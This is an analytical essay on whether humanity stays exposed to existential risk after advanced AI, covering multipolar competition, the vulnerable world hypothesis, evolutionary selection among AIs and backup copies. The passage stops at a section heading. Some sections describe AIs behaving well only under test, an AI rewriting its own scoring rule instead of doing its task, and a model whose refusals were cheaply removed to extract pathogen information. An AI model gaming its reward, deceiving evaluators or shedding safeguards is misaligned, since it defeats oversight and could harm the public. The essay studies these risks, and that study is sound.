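The AI researcher Andrew Critch worries that many agents could together cause a catastrophe that none of them intends. In *My May 2023 priorities for AI x-safety* (2023), he estimates about a 50 percent chance that interactions among many AGI systems will drive humanity extinct, some years after people have made each system "safe". Here "safe" means only that a system obeys its creators and users.

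Critch expects people to lose control of the world economy gradually, until some combination of pollution, exhausted resources and armed conflict kills everyone. A company's AI might obey its owners perfectly while increasing production in a way that slightly harms everybody else. If thousands of companies do the same, the combined harm could be fatal. Making each AI more obedient would not help, because the AIs would cause the harm partly by obeying their owners.

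In the Future of Life Institute interview *Andrew Critch on AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety* (2020), Critch already considered competition among multiple AIs and the people behind them the most likely source of existential risk. His 2023 estimate for extinction caused by a single out-of-control AI is lower, at 15 to 25 percent. Overall, he gives humanity about a 20 percent chance of surviving the next 50 years.

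A 50 percent risk spread evenly over 50 years is about 1.4 percent a year, fourteen times the risk from the 1,000 independent actors. But Critch does not derive the estimate from a model, and it depends on people continuing to compete in this way even as the damage becomes obvious. He thinks a major international effort to regulate AI could improve the odds but is unlikely.

One reader replied that people with safe AGIs could ask them to solve the problem of bargaining and cooperation. This is a good reply to the claim that individual safety is worthless, because an AGI could find agreements that human negotiators would miss and calculate the damage from competition before it became irreversible. The reader added that the plan would fail if AGIs were bad at this kind of problem, which is partly philosophical. For example, deciding how to divide the gains from cooperation raises questions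 about fairness that more computing power may not settle.

Critch had no complete solution, but his best guess was that the world would need comprehensive rules or norms for the use of computing power, broad enough to cover digital copies of human minds. These would have to leave people free to think and use AI while preventing them from destroying civilisation. An AGI might help design such rules, but its owners would still have to accept them.

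### Why clever agents might still fight

Suppose two AGI-run states dispute resources worth 100, and each would suffer losses of 10 in a war. If each has a 50 percent chance of winning everything, each can expect a net gain of 40 from fighting. Any split that gives each side between 40 and 60 is better for both than war. A clever negotiator could easily find such a split, so a lack of cleverness is not the main obstacle to peace.

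Private information can make agreement impossible. If each state has secret weapons and believes it has a 70 percent chance of winning, each expects to gain 60 from war, and no division of 100 gives both of them 60. They could correct their mistake by revealing their weapons, but some weapons lose their value once the enemy knows about them. For example, a cyberweapon stops working if the enemy learns which software flaw it exploits and fixes it.

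Even with perfect information, the two sides may be unable to commit to a peaceful split. Suppose the states are equal today, but one is growing so fast that next year it will have an 80 percent chance of winning a war. It could then expect 70 from war and would accept no less, leaving at most 30 for its rival. The rival does better to attack now, when it can expect 40. The growing state would promise to keep an even split forever, but it will have a reason to break that promise as soon as it is stronger.

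AGIs might be much better than people at making believable promises. They could inspect each other's code, or jointly build a system that enforced their agreement. But each would have to prove that it was really running the code it showed, and that it had no hidden copies. One participant in an online discussion pointed out that almost any method that lets AIs trust one another would also help people oversee them. If so, the AGIs most able to keep the peace would also be the easiest for people to check. Their owners might refuse inspections, however, because these would expose military and commercial secrets.

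Speed makes both problems worse. *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?* considers a world in which many people control AGIs that follow orders and can rapidly improve themselves. Vicious people might order their AGIs to attack first while better people were still hoping for peace. A reader objected that rapid growth should help defenders as much as attackers. The reply was that the worst actors would probably start first, since others would be reluctant to turn over even the Moon to military production, let alone the Earth. If military capacity doubled every month, a six-month head start would give the attacker 64 times the capacity of its rivals.

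The post also predicts that the first groups to control AGI will probably attempt a pivotal act before such systems spread, even if it is risky. In that case, the multipolar world might be brief, and the attempt to end it would be the most dangerous moment.

Fast attacks also leave people little time to decide how to respond. If a state let its AGI retaliate automatically, a false alarm could start a war. If an AGI faced 1,000 ambiguous alarms a year and wrongly retaliated in one case in a million, it alone would create a 0.1 percent risk of wrongful retaliation each year. Speed could also help, because AGIs could exchange thousands of proposals during a crisis that would give human diplomats time for only a few. They could do this only if they had agreed in advance on how to communicate and whom to believe.

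Competition can reward risky behaviour even without the threat of war. For example, two companies might race for a market worth 100 to the winner, and each could skip a safety test that would delay its product. If only one company skips the test, its chance of winning rises from 50 to 80 percent, but it adds a 1 percent risk of a catastrophe that would cost each company 1,000. On average it gains 30 and loses 10, so it benefits from skipping the test. Its rival then has the same incentive, because skipping the test would raise its own chance from 20 back to 50 percent.

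If both companies skip the test, neither improves its chance of winning, and everyone faces about a 2 percent risk of catastrophe. An obedient AGI advising either company on how to maximise its profits would correctly recommend skipping the test. Both companies would be better off if they could make each other take it, and the public would gain even more, because the companies' calculations ignore most of the people whom a catastrophe would kill.

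An outside authority could require the test, or the companies' AGIs could negotiate a binding agreement and monitor it. To protect humanity for millions of years, the agreement would also have to bind newcomers who never signed it and successors much more capable than the original parties. If it could do all that, the world would in effect have a singleton, in Bostrom's broad sense.

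## Would new technology keep creating new dangers?

Any agreement that kept the peace between superintelligences would have to cover weapons that nobody has invented yet. Thorstad argues in *High risk, low reward* that more powerful technology suggests that "future risk will be higher, not lower than current risk". This applies especially to a technological singularity, which would make the increase in power larger and more sudden.

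The argument must also assume that control improves more slowly than destructive power. Suppose new technology leads to ten times as many attempts at mass destruction. If safeguards used to stop 90 percent of attempts and now stop 99 percent, the same number succeed as before. If they now stop only 95 percent, five times as many succeed. Thorstad does not try to prove that control will fall behind.

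History gives some reason to think that control will keep up with more powerful technology. Nielsen (2024), in *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?*, observes that violence between people has declined over the past four centuries, even though technology has made individuals much more powerful. But police can fail to prevent thousands of murders without endangering civilisation, whereas a single failure to stop a weapon that kills everyone would end it.

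### The urn of inventions

Bostrom, in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. White balls are beneficial inventions, and grey ones are moderately harmful or mixed. A black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Humanity cannot put a ball back once it has drawn one. It has not yet drawn a black ball, which Bostrom attributes to luck.

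The physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933. A nuclear bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are hard to make. Bostrom imagines a world in which a battery, a piece of metal and two sheets of glass would have been enough. In that world, Szilard could not have persuaded other physicists to keep quiet without telling them why, which would have spread the secret. No government could have confiscated all the glass and metal. Once millions of people knew how to build a bomb, hundreds of them would probably have used one.

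The vulnerable world hypothesis is that if technology keeps developing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves what Bostrom calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". This condition has three features. States cannot reliably prevent individuals and small groups from committing crimes, even ones that almost everyone condemns. There is also no reliable way to solve global coordination problems. And people and states have a wide range of motives, with a few willing to destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves.

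Bostrom defines devastation as anything at least as bad as the death of 15 percent of the world's population, or a drop in world output of more than half that lasts over a decade. Humanity might recover from that, so the hypothesis could be true even if no technology ever caused an existential catastrophe. Bostrom mentions a stricter version in which the default outcome is an existential catastrophe, and only that version bears directly on the window of vulnerability. He considers it an open question whether the hypothesis is true, but thinks nobody should be confident that it is false. Bertrand Russell may have expressed an early version in the House of Lords in 1945, after the bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki, according to the EA Forum's entry on the hypothesis.

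### Four kinds of vulnerability

Bostrom divides the possible black balls by how they would cause devastation.

| Vulnerability | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Type 1 | Mass destruction becomes easy for individuals or small groups | Nuclear bombs made from glass, metal and a battery |
| Type 2a | Powerful actors have an incentive to cause mass destruction, or to risk it | A nuclear first strike that leaves the enemy unable to retaliate |
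| Type 2b | Many people gain from doing slight damage, and the damage adds up | A climate several times more sensitive to carbon dioxide |
| Type 0 | A technology has a hidden danger, and even people who cooperate decide to use it | A physics experiment that unexpectedly destroys the planet |

A race to build superintelligence could itself be an example of Type 2a, because it can reward developers for neglecting safety.

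Bostrom argues that halting all technological development is unrealistic, and that permanent stagnation would itself be an existential catastrophe. He also considers a milder policy, "differential technological development", which would delay dangerous technologies and speed up protective ones. This could postpone the danger, but it would not be enough if a weapon remained much easier to build than any defence against it.

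Changing people's motives would also do little against weapons that are easy to make. Suppose a million people are willing to destroy civilisation, and a new weapon might require anywhere from one to a million of them, with each tenfold range equally likely. Halving the number of willing people would then reduce the risk by only 5 percent, because the weapon would probably require far fewer than half a million.

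The remaining remedies are preventive policing and global governance. Bostrom illustrates extreme policing with a "High-tech Panopticon", in which everyone wears a neck tag fitted with cameras and microphones. AI would analyse the recordings and alert human officers to suspicious behaviour. He estimates that monitoring everyone at about $140 per person a year would cost less than 1 percent of world output.

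Policing alone could not prevent a nuclear first strike, because the attacker would be a state. Preventing one would require global governance strong enough to make states disarm or keep the peace. A pandemic weapon that anyone could make might require both policing and global governance, since one state that refused to police its citizens would endanger all the others. Governments might also have to build these systems before they knew which weapon they were guarding against, because building them could take years and a dangerous discovery might spread within days.

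Bostrom does not judge whether this protection would be worth the risk of despotism. Even if the hypothesis is true, humanity's exposure could still end, because a singleton run by a superintelligence could supply both the policing and the governance. The hypothesis gives more reason to expect continuing danger in a multipolar world, which would probably lack one or both.

### What happens when the draws speed up?

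Suppose each major invention independently has a chance $q$ of being fatal. The chance of surviving $n$ inventions is then

$$(1-q)^n$$

If $q$ is one in a thousand and people make ten major inventions a century, the risk is about 1 percent a century. If a singularity makes invention ten times as fast, the risk rises to 9.5 percent a century.

| Inventions | Chance of surviving them all | Time at the old pace | Time at ten times the pace |
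|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 99 percent | 100 years | 10 years |
| 100 | 90 percent | 1,000 years | 100 years |
| 1,000 | 37 percent | 10,000 years | 1,000 years |
| 10,000 | 1 in 22,000 | 100,000 years | 10,000 years |

In this model, speed changes when the danger comes but not the chance of surviving a given number of inventions. In reality, speed would probably make each invention more dangerous by leaving less time to respond. If every invention needs a safeguard that takes 20 years to put in place, about two inventions would be unprotected at any time at the old pace, compared with about 20 at ten times that pace. A superintelligence could design safeguards faster, but people might still need years to negotiate treaties and build factories.

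The absence of a fatal invention so far is less reassuring than it seems. Suppose humanity has made 1,000 major inventions safely, and that before the first one, every possible proportion of fatal inventions was equally likely. The chance that the next invention is fatal would then be one in 1,002, but the chance of surviving another 1,000 would be only about 50 percent. Someone who gave extra weight to the possibility that no inventions are fatal would be more optimistic.

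This calculation treats all inventions as draws from the same mixture. Bostrom suggests that the urn is more like a tube, because some inventions are out of reach until people have made others. The inventions further down may be more dangerous, so the safety of the wheel and the steam engine is poor evidence about the safety of engineered pathogens.

Even if the mix of safe and dangerous technologies stays the same, the estimated risk falls too slowly for anyone to survive an endless series of new technologies, so it matters whether the series ends.

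### Would technological maturity end the danger?

If only a finite number of major inventions remain before technological maturity, the risk from new inventions will eventually end. With 500 inventions left and a one-in-a-thousand risk of existential catastrophe from each, humanity would have a 61 percent chance of surviving them all. A singularity might bring technological maturity within decades instead of thousands of years.

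Whether inventions run out depends partly on what counts as an invention. The laws of physics may allow only a limited number of kinds of machine, but a genome of 10,000 letters has more than $10^{6000}$ possible sequences, far too many for anyone to test. Even a mature civilisation would therefore have to rely on general defences, such as the barriers that Shulman recommends. Bostrom also counts ideologies and ways of organising people as technologies. These might keep changing after engineers had nothing left to invent, and a new ideology could lead people to misuse an old weapon.

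Even if humanity stops inventing things, it will still have the inventions it has already made. An experiment that might destroy the planet the first time anyone tries it poses a step risk, which ends once people have survived the first attempt. A weapon that anyone can make poses a state risk, which continues for as long as people know how to make it. If just five of the 500 inventions each left a one-in-a-million yearly risk of an attack that would wipe out humanity, there would be an even chance of such an attack within about 139,000 years of the last discovery.

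Forgetting a dangerous technology would not reliably remove the danger. In Bostrom's example of easy nuclear bombs, civilisation might collapse until nobody could make glass or electricity, but survivors would pass down the knowledge of how to make the bombs. Even if they forgot it, their descendants would rediscover it when they took up physics again. Bostrom writes that a vulnerability closes when people can afford adequate protection, and that the world becomes permanently vulnerable if no protection is possible. He allows that destruction might still have the advantage over protection even at technological maturity.

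Technological maturity would still make a protective superintelligence's job much easier, because no rival could surprise it with a new kind of weapon. But the superintelligence would have to guard against the existing kinds for as long as humanity lasted.

### Could a superintelligence foresee a fatal discovery?

A superintelligence might also recognise black balls before drawing them. In an adapted version of Bostrom's urn, the balls have different textures, which offer clues to their colour. People have sometimes judged correctly in advance whether a technology would be catastrophic. In 1942 the physicist Edward Teller worried that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Robert Oppenheimer, who led the Los Alamos laboratory, ordered calculations, which indicated that it would not, and the first nuclear test in 1945 confirmed this.

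*ASI existential risk* (Nielsen, 2025) describes a more recent success. Some biologists had been working towards making mirror bacteria, whose molecules would be mirror images of the normal ones. They realised that immune systems might fail to recognise such bacteria, which could then spread unchecked and cause a mass extinction. Many of these scientists published a warning in 2024 and abandoned the work before anyone had made mirror bacteria.

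But experts can also be badly wrong. Nielsen (2026), in *Which Future?*, recalls Castle Bravo, an American thermonuclear test in 1954. Its designers expected an explosion of 6 megatons and got 15, and the fallout exposed more than a thousand people to serious levels of radiation. They had assumed that only one of the two forms of lithium in the bomb would contribute to the reaction, but both did. As Bostrom points out, it was lucky that the mistake was in this calculation and not in the one about whether a nuclear explosion would ignite the atmosphere.

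Because a safety calculation may be wrong, the true risk can be much higher than the calculated one. Suppose scientists calculate that an experiment has a one-in-a-billion chance of destroying the world. If there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that they have made a serious mistake, and a one-in-a-hundred chance of disaster if they have, the true risk is about one in 100,000. Ten thousand such experiments would carry a combined risk of 9.5 percent. A superintelligence that made serious mistakes a thousand times less often would reduce that risk to about 0.01 percent.

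Foresight could therefore greatly reduce the risk of accidents, but reasoning cannot replace every experiment. Nielsen notes that science depends on many facts that somebody has to observe, sometimes over long periods. A superintelligence might have to release a new organism to learn whether it is safe in the wild.

Studying a danger can also create one. To find out whether a virus could cause a pandemic, a superintelligence might have to work out its design, which someone could then steal. Nielsen gives the example of the anthrax letters that killed five people in the United States in 2001. The FBI later said it believed the sender was Bruce Ivins, an army biodefence researcher.

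Even when people foresee a danger, they may not avoid it. Bostrom imagines that the wartime physicists had found a 1 percent chance that an atomic bomb would ignite the atmosphere, and needed another ten years to settle the question. They might have tested the bomb anyway because they feared Hitler would get one first. A superintelligence that foresaw a fatal discovery would also have to stop everyone else from making it.

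### Why alignment might not be enough

Nielsen worries that there may be a "recipe for ruin", a cheap and easily made technology that could end humanity or kill more than 90 percent of people. His version of the vulnerable world is more extreme than Bostrom's, because Bostrom's black balls may be expensive and difficult to make.

Nielsen argues that a system that understands nature well enough to bring enormous benefits will also find ways to do enormous harm. Quantum mechanics helped produce modern medicine and electronics, but also nuclear weapons. A superintelligence could discover in years what would otherwise take centuries. If it were aligned with its user, a doomsday cult could ask it for a weapon. If it refused, the cult could look for another that would comply. Once some people can build an aligned superintelligence, others can probably build an unaligned one or remove the safeguards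 from a copy.

Nielsen cites an experiment by the biologist Kevin Esvelt and colleagues, who asked participants to use an AI model to find out how to obtain the 1918 influenza virus. The original model usually refused malicious requests. A modified version gave some participants nearly all the key information, and the modification cost only a few hundred dollars. Nielsen acknowledges that they could have found the information in other ways, though perhaps more slowly. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence that people can cheaply remove a model's safeguards than that this model made a pandemic more likely.

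Nielsen also thinks work on alignment speeds up the arrival of dangerous AI. Training with human feedback made chatbots more polite and helpful, which contributed to the success of ChatGPT and to the AI race that followed. He still considers alignment necessary, but compares it to arm strength for an Olympic swimmer, who can build too much of it while neglecting everything else.

The AI safety researcher Steve Byrnes replied that if a superintelligence will become a singleton, alignment is the goal. Nielsen answered that alignment would still be only a means to safety, and that companies already have commercial reasons to work on it. This is a reasonable answer about what researchers should do next, but it does not show that an aligned singleton would fail to protect humanity. Nielsen himself makes an exception for a single organisation that rises to "totalitarian dominance". Shulman's aligned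 AIs, which would vastly outnumber any rogue system, might also prevent the spread of dangerous technology. Nielsen's argument is strongest before any such protector exists, or if none ever does.

Others doubt that recipes for ruin are possible, because causing great destruction usually takes a lot of effort. Nielsen offers fire as a counterexample, since one person can start one for free. In 2014 the United States spent about $273 billion on fire protection and still lost $55 billion to fires. This example shows that a tiny effort can cause enormous damage, but not that it could kill everyone. Nielsen admits that neither side can prove its case, and that people's intuitions seem to depend on their training.

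A third reply is that governance improves along with technology. If people in 5000 BCE had heard that individuals would one day have a thousand times their destructive power, they would have expected ruin. Instead, their descendants developed the rule of law and democracy. Nielsen accepts this but thinks it would be foolish to assume that institutions will improve fast enough this time, because the rule of law and democracy took thousands of years to develop and a singularity might allow only decades.

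### Nielsen's proposals for safety

Nielsen calls his alternative "coceleration", in which people develop safety and new capabilities together and never let safety fall behind. He thinks civilisation would have to keep doing this for as long as technology advances. Even machines that had wiped out humanity would have to avoid destroying one another. If he is right, inventing an aligned superintelligence could not by itself end humanity's exposure to existential catastrophe.

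Markets provide some safety. After several crashes of the de Havilland Comet, the first commercial jet airliner, its sales never recovered and other companies learned to build safer aircraft. But CFCs harmed everyone slowly, and their buyers had little reason to stop using them until governments agreed to a ban. Nielsen expects many dangers from superintelligence to resemble those of CFCs, so he wants more people to work on safety that companies have no commercial reason to provide.

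One of Nielsen's suggestions is a tax on dangerous AI, which would make companies pay for the risks they impose on others. Setting the rate would be very hard. The Obama, Trump and Biden administrations put the social cost of a tonne of carbon dioxide at roughly $50, less than $10 and more than $200 respectively, and the danger of an AI is even harder to measure. Nielsen notes that the correct tax on a system that could wipe out humanity would be essentially unlimited. That amounts to a ban, which governments would have to enforce everywhere.

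Nielsen also proposes "Provably Beneficial Surveillance", which would prevent catastrophes while protecting people's freedom. Companies that make about 80 percent of the world's synthetic DNA already check orders against a database of known pathogens. Encryption could let them do this without revealing a customer's design to the screening service. They could also store encrypted records that investigators could open only with something like a search warrant, for example after an outbreak. This would give the authorities much less power than Bostrom's cameras. Nielsen still regards such surveillance as a last resort and is not sure it is possible once recipes for ruin are widely known.

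Surveillance also works only if the watchers recognise what they see. Nielsen imagines a nineteenth-century military leader visiting the Manhattan Project. The visitor could tell from its size and secrecy that it was important, but would have no idea why anyone wanted to enrich uranium. People watching a superintelligence might be equally baffled. They would probably need another superintelligence to explain what the first was doing, and they would have to be able to trust the explanation.

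## Can an aligned superintelligence be undone by evolution?

A superintelligence that people could trust at first might not stay that way. Its values could change at random, but a vote among many copies could cancel out those changes. Natural selection is harder to cancel because it pushes in one direction. Parts of a machine civilisation that copy themselves more than others become more common, even if neither people nor the superintelligence wants them to.

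### When does selection act on machines?

*Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (Hendrycks, 2023) applies the biologist Richard Lewontin's three conditions for natural selection to AI. Individuals must vary, later ones must resemble earlier ones, and some kinds must spread faster than others. AI can meet these conditions without genes because AI systems differ in their goals and abilities, developers build new versions from old ones, and companies copy whatever succeeds.

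Suppose one company tells its AI never to break the law, and another tells its AI only to avoid getting caught. The second AI has more options, so it will sometimes earn more, and rivals will imitate it. Dishonest AIs could spread this way even if hardly anyone wanted them.

This could happen quickly. If a selfish kind of AI starts as one in a million and spreads 1 percent faster than the others in each generation, it will make up half the population after about 1,400 generations. That would take less than four years at one generation a day, or 14 hours at 100 generations an hour, a rate Hendrycks considers possible.

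In *The Selfish Machine?*, the philosophers Boudry and Friederich accept that AI development meets Lewontin's conditions but deny that selfishness follows. Dog breeding meets the conditions too, yet many dogs are meek and obedient because breeders stop aggressive ones from reproducing. Blind selection tends to produce selfish creatures, but the results of breeding depend on what breeders select for. Those results can still be dangerous, since some people breed fighting dogs and armies may want lethal AI. But Boudry and Friederich expect selection to make AIs selfish only if the AIs "go feral", copying themselves and competing without human supervision.

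They also point out that nuclear power, like air travel, became safer despite commercial competition. The comparison is only partly reassuring, because plane crashes are obvious, while an AI might behave well only during tests. Hendrycks compares this to Volkswagen's cars, whose software reduced their emissions when it detected a test. Boudry and Friederich answer that an AI would already have to be selfish to hide its selfishness, so deception cannot explain where the selfishness came from. That is true, but a little selfishness could arise by accident and then spread if tests missed it.

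Control doesn't have to be perfect to prevent this. Suppose an unauthorised program copies itself every 10 days on average. If inspectors delete each copy after an average of five days, each program makes an average of half a copy, and the outbreak ends after about two programs in total. If deletion takes an average of 20 days, each program makes an average of two copies, and a new outbreak has a 50 percent chance of growing without limit. Among ten such outbreaks, at least one almost certainly would.

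Selection matters when AI systems vary, pass on their traits and spread at different rates, and when central control is too weak to remove unwanted systems faster than they multiply. All four conditions could easily hold in a multipolar world. Hendrycks suggests that AIs might cooperate to restrain selfish ones, but this would fail if one AI became stronger than all the others combined, or if the group turned against people.

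A singleton might remove the fourth condition. Boudry and Friederich ask why an AI far more intelligent than people would submit to blind evolution when it could plan its own development.

### The argument from substrate needs

Forrest Landry and Remmelt Ellen, two writers on AI safety, argue that an aligned superintelligence could not avoid being undone by evolution. *Substrate Needs Convergence*, a series of posts, introduces their theory. The "substrate" is the material that makes up a machine or an organism. According to the theory, if AI could maintain and rebuild itself without people, evolutionary pressure would gradually make any ecosystem of such machines expand until the Earth was uninhabitable for biological life.

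The more familiar worry is instrumental convergence, the idea that an AI with almost any goal will see that staying switched on and gaining resources would help it reach that goal. *The convergent dynamic we missed* contrasts this with substrate needs convergence, in which parts that happen to cause their own survival and spread become more common, without any machine having to plan it.

*What if Alignment is Not Enough?* sets out the argument in eight premises and a conclusion:

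1. No system can fully sense, model or control its surroundings.
2. A machine that repairs, upgrades or copies itself causes effects it can't foresee.
3. Because of these effects, some of its parts grow more than it intended.
4. Selection favours those parts over parts that serve the machine's original goals.
5. Preventing this would take more control than any system can have.
6. Parts that best serve their own needs gradually replace the others.
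7. Machines and living things need incompatible conditions.
8. Self-sustaining machines have a competitive advantage over living things.
9. A superintelligence will therefore eventually expand and destroy all biological life, whatever its original goals.

The argument also applies to a singleton, because it treats a superintelligence as a population of parts. Hendrycks gives a human example of parts working against each other. In 2010, one US government agency urged Americans to eat more cheese while another urged them to eat less saturated fat.

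The third premise includes copying errors, but a part might also change because it learned new code, someone assembled its hardware differently, or it became connected to something new. The post compares the result to cancer, in which the immune system suppresses most cells that start to grow out of control, but a few escape and kill the body.

In support of the seventh premise, the post notes that making silicon wafers requires temperatures and chemicals that would kill people. Humans have a reason to stop before they ruin the natural world, because they would die with it. Machines that did not depend on it would lack that reason.

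The post claims only that the argument is plausible, though some of its supporters think they can prove it. Supporters and critics agree that most of the dispute is about the fifth premise. One participant in the discussion expressed it as a formula. If $x$ is an AI's capability, its effect on the world is

$$y = x^a - x^b$$

where $a$ describes how fast the power of its control system grows with capability, and $b$ how fast the amount it has to control grows. If $a$ is 2 and $b$ is 3, an AI with a capability of 2 has an effect of −4. An AI with a capability below 1 does some good, but never more than about 0.15, which might be too little to protect anyone. If $a$ is 3 and $b$ is 2, the effect at a capability of 2 is +4 instead. The fifth premise amounts to the claim that $b$ is larger than $a$, and the formula gives no reason to believe it.

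Supporters cite a theorem in computer science that no program can determine, for every possible program, whether its behaviour has a given property. They conclude that nothing could determine whether a learning AI will stay safe. But the theorem does not rule out proving that a particular program is safe. Claude, for example, proved security properties of particular software libraries. A superintelligence could choose to build itself using only parts it had checked. Checking would be much harder if the parts kept rewriting themselves, and a proof about software would not cover everything that a factory does to the air and water.

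### Replies to the argument

One reply disputes the fifth premise. Engineers already run complicated systems with very low failure rates, using backups that cancel small errors before they accumulate, and a superintelligence should be even better at this. A supporter of the argument answered that control fails in the places nobody thought to check, citing a Boeing aircraft that lost a door in flight even though two earlier disasters had given the company every reason to be careful.

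The example shows that control can fail, but the fifth premise requires that it must eventually fail everywhere. A superintelligence could keep control without foreseeing every effect if it removed unwanted parts faster than they multiplied. Parts that each do only slight harm, like the companies in Critch's scenario, would be harder to control because each might pass inspection.

In the comments on *What if Alignment is Not Enough?*, Dakara proposed a hundred layers of defence that monitor one another. Even if each layer missed half of all dangerous changes, only about one in $10^{30}$ would get past all hundred, provided the layers failed independently. But their failures might not be independent, because they might all miss the same unfamiliar kind of change.

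Dakara also argued that stable values and security systems can be attractors, states a system tends to return to after a disturbance. The superintelligence could even make its own survival depend on ours, with a mechanism that would shut it down if its existence became unsafe for people. This would supply the restraint that machines otherwise lack. Dakara accepts that selection pushes towards growth but denies that it must overpower the forces that oppose it, so this reply also disputes the fifth premise. The post's author agreed that the relative strength of these forces is a crux and needs rigorous investigation. This is a substantial concession, because the argument's conclusion holds only if selection is always stronger.

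Dakara's example against the fourth premise is less convincing. People today have fewer children than their grandparents did, although selection favours having more. But this decline has lasted only a few generations, and if the desire for a large family is partly heritable, selection may eventually reverse it.

Another reply is that the third premise fails because error correction can make digital copying so accurate that selection has almost nothing to act on. But accuracy alone does not stop evolution. Boudry and Friederich cite an error rate of at most about one in ten billion per letter of DNA for organisms with complex cells. At that rate, more than 99.8 percent of copies of a yeast genome, which has about 12 million letters, would be perfect, yet yeast still evolves. Computers can copy far more accurately. Supporters of the argument accept that error correction works for individual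 digits but doubt that it could work for a large neural network or an entire automated economy. Even perfect copying would not remove the variation that comes from learning and rebuilding.

A superintelligence could also remove that variation by not modifying itself, merging its parts or staying simpler than it needed to be. These measures target the second and third premises. The post's author replied that an AI that learns must change, and that an AI that limits itself would lose to one that does not. The second objection would not apply to a singleton, which would have no such rival, but a singleton might still need to learn in order to recognise a new weapon or disease.

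An aligned superintelligence could perhaps notice the problem and shut itself down, if it did so early. Once its parts had spread around the world, a shutdown might select for those that were hardest to switch off.

The most practical reply doesn't dispute any of the eight premises. Dakara compared an aligned superintelligence to a guardian angel, which cannot foresee everything but protects people better than they could protect themselves. It might help for 20 years and then destroy itself before selection could corrupt it. Suppose that unaided humanity faces a one-in-six risk of existential catastrophe each century, and that a superintelligence would remove this risk but have a 1 percent chance per century of succumbing to selection, with fatal results for humanity. Humanity would then have an even chance of lasting about 6,900 years instead of 380. This would be a good reason to build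 the superintelligence, but humanity would still be exposed to existential catastrophe.

The outcome depends on how fast selection works. Some supporters expect near-total extinction within a few hundred years, but the argument's premises don't give a rate. If the process took a trillion years, the argument could be correct and still make almost no difference.

### Could a protector stop protecting?

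Menezes (2016), in *Non-Evolutionary Superintelligences Do Nothing, Eventually*, argues that a superintelligence free of evolutionary pressure would eventually do nothing. Evolved creatures ultimately aim to persist, because evolution eliminates lineages that don't. A designed AI instead aims to maximise a utility function, a rule its makers wrote to score outcomes. Menezes thinks a superintelligence would eventually find a way to rewrite this rule, since by definition it could defeat any safeguard people devised.

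Menezes illustrates this with a puzzle in which an AI slides eight numbered tiles into order. The AI gets 100 points for finishing, minus one for each move, so a puzzle that takes two moves earns at most 98. Menezes then lets the AI rewrite the scoring rule so that every arrangement earns an infinite score. Because that is higher than any score it could get by solving the puzzle, the AI rewrites the rule instead of moving the tiles.

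A superintelligence that protected humanity might likewise give itself a perfect score for safety and then ignore a real plague. People would be exposed to catastrophe again, perhaps after they had forgotten how to protect themselves, even though the superintelligence was not hostile.

This prediction conflicts with Bostrom's claim that a friendly superintelligence would preserve its goals. An agent that wants people to be safe would judge any change to its goal by the goal it has now. It would foresee that people would die if it stopped caring about them, so it would refuse the change. Likewise, in the puzzle, rewriting the rule and then doing nothing scores −1 under the original rule, while solving the puzzle scores 98. Menezes gets the opposite result because the AI in the example uses the new rule to judge the rewrite.

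A superintelligence's behavior would therefore depend on whether it wanted people to be safe or wanted a high score for keeping them safe. Its makers might accidentally make it want the score when they meant it to want people to be safe. Idleness is a real possibility, but Menezes is wrong to treat it as inevitable.

Menezes adds that locking a designed superintelligence's goal more securely could make the system more dangerous, by giving it more time to start an evolutionary process before it fell idle. But an agent that wanted to preserve its goal would have a strong reason not to create competitors that might replace it.

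Competition would also change the effect of self-modification. Hendrycks expects that if rival AIs could edit their own values, those that came to value only their own spread would displace the rest. If humanity kept many competing AIs as protectors in case some fell idle, selfish AIs could therefore replace the idle ones.

A safer remedy is to restart a protector from a stored copy whenever it stops. Suppose each copy runs for 50 years on average, people then need a year to restart it, and the risk during that year matches the yearly risk implied by Ord's estimate for this century. Humanity would have an even chance of lasting about 19,000 years, so even short gaps could prolong its exposure to catastrophe. Several protectors restarted at different times could cover most of one another's gaps.

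## Does spreading through space end the exposure?

Several protectors can cover for one another only if no single event can disable them all, and the same is true of settlements in space. Suppose humanity has ten settlements, each with a 10 percent chance of dying out in any century. If these chances are independent, the chance of losing all ten in the same century is

$$0.1^{10} = 0.0000000001$$

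or one in ten billion. If the survivors resettled every lost world before the next century began, humanity would have an even chance of lasting about 690 billion years. If they never resettled any, it would have an even chance of lasting only about 2,600 years.

A shared risk is a danger that can destroy every settlement at once. If the ten settlements also faced a shared risk of 0.1 percent a century, humanity would have an even chance of lasting about 69,000 years, and a thousand more settlements would make almost no difference.

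### How many backups would be enough?

Sandberg and Armstrong (2012), in *Indefinite survival through backup copies*, worked out how fast the number of copies must grow to give something a chance of surviving forever. The copies could be settlements, digital minds or stored data. Let $\mu$ be the chance that any one copy dies out in a given period, and $N(t)$ the number of copies in period $t$. If losses are independent and survivors replace them, the chance of surviving forever is

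$$\left(1-\mu^{N(1)}\right)\left(1-\mu^{N(2)}\right)\left(1-\mu^{N(3)}\right)\cdots$$

As with any series of hazards, this is above zero only if the terms $\mu^{N(t)}$ add up to a finite sum. A fixed number of copies fails, because every term is then the same. But the number can grow very slowly. Suppose it grows with the logarithm of time, so that $N(t) = \log_a t$, which adds one copy each time $t$ is multiplied by $a$. Then

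$$\mu^{\log_a t} = \frac{1}{t^{\,b}}, \qquad b = \frac{\ln(1/\mu)}{\ln a}$$

The sum of these terms is finite only if $b$ is greater than 1, which means that $a$ must be less than $1/\mu$.

If each settlement has a 10 percent chance of dying out per century, a civilisation has a chance of surviving forever only if its number of settlements grows by more than one for every tenfold increase in time. If it started with two settlements and added two more for every tenfold increase, that chance would be about 98 percent. It would need only 14 settlements after 100 million years and 20 after 100 billion, though it would have to keep replacing about a tenth of them each century.

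The method tolerates some dependence between copies. If half of them always survived or were destroyed together, a civilisation would need just under twice as many. Sandberg and Armstrong also consider faults in the system that detects losses and sends replacements. Several independent systems could check for those faults, and further systems could check the checkers.

None of this helps against a shared risk that never shrinks towards zero, and Sandberg and Armstrong expect such risks to dominate in practice. The number of copies also cannot grow forever, because the expansion of the universe will eventually carry distant galaxies out of reach, and matter may not be stable enough to store anything.

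### Thorstad's objection

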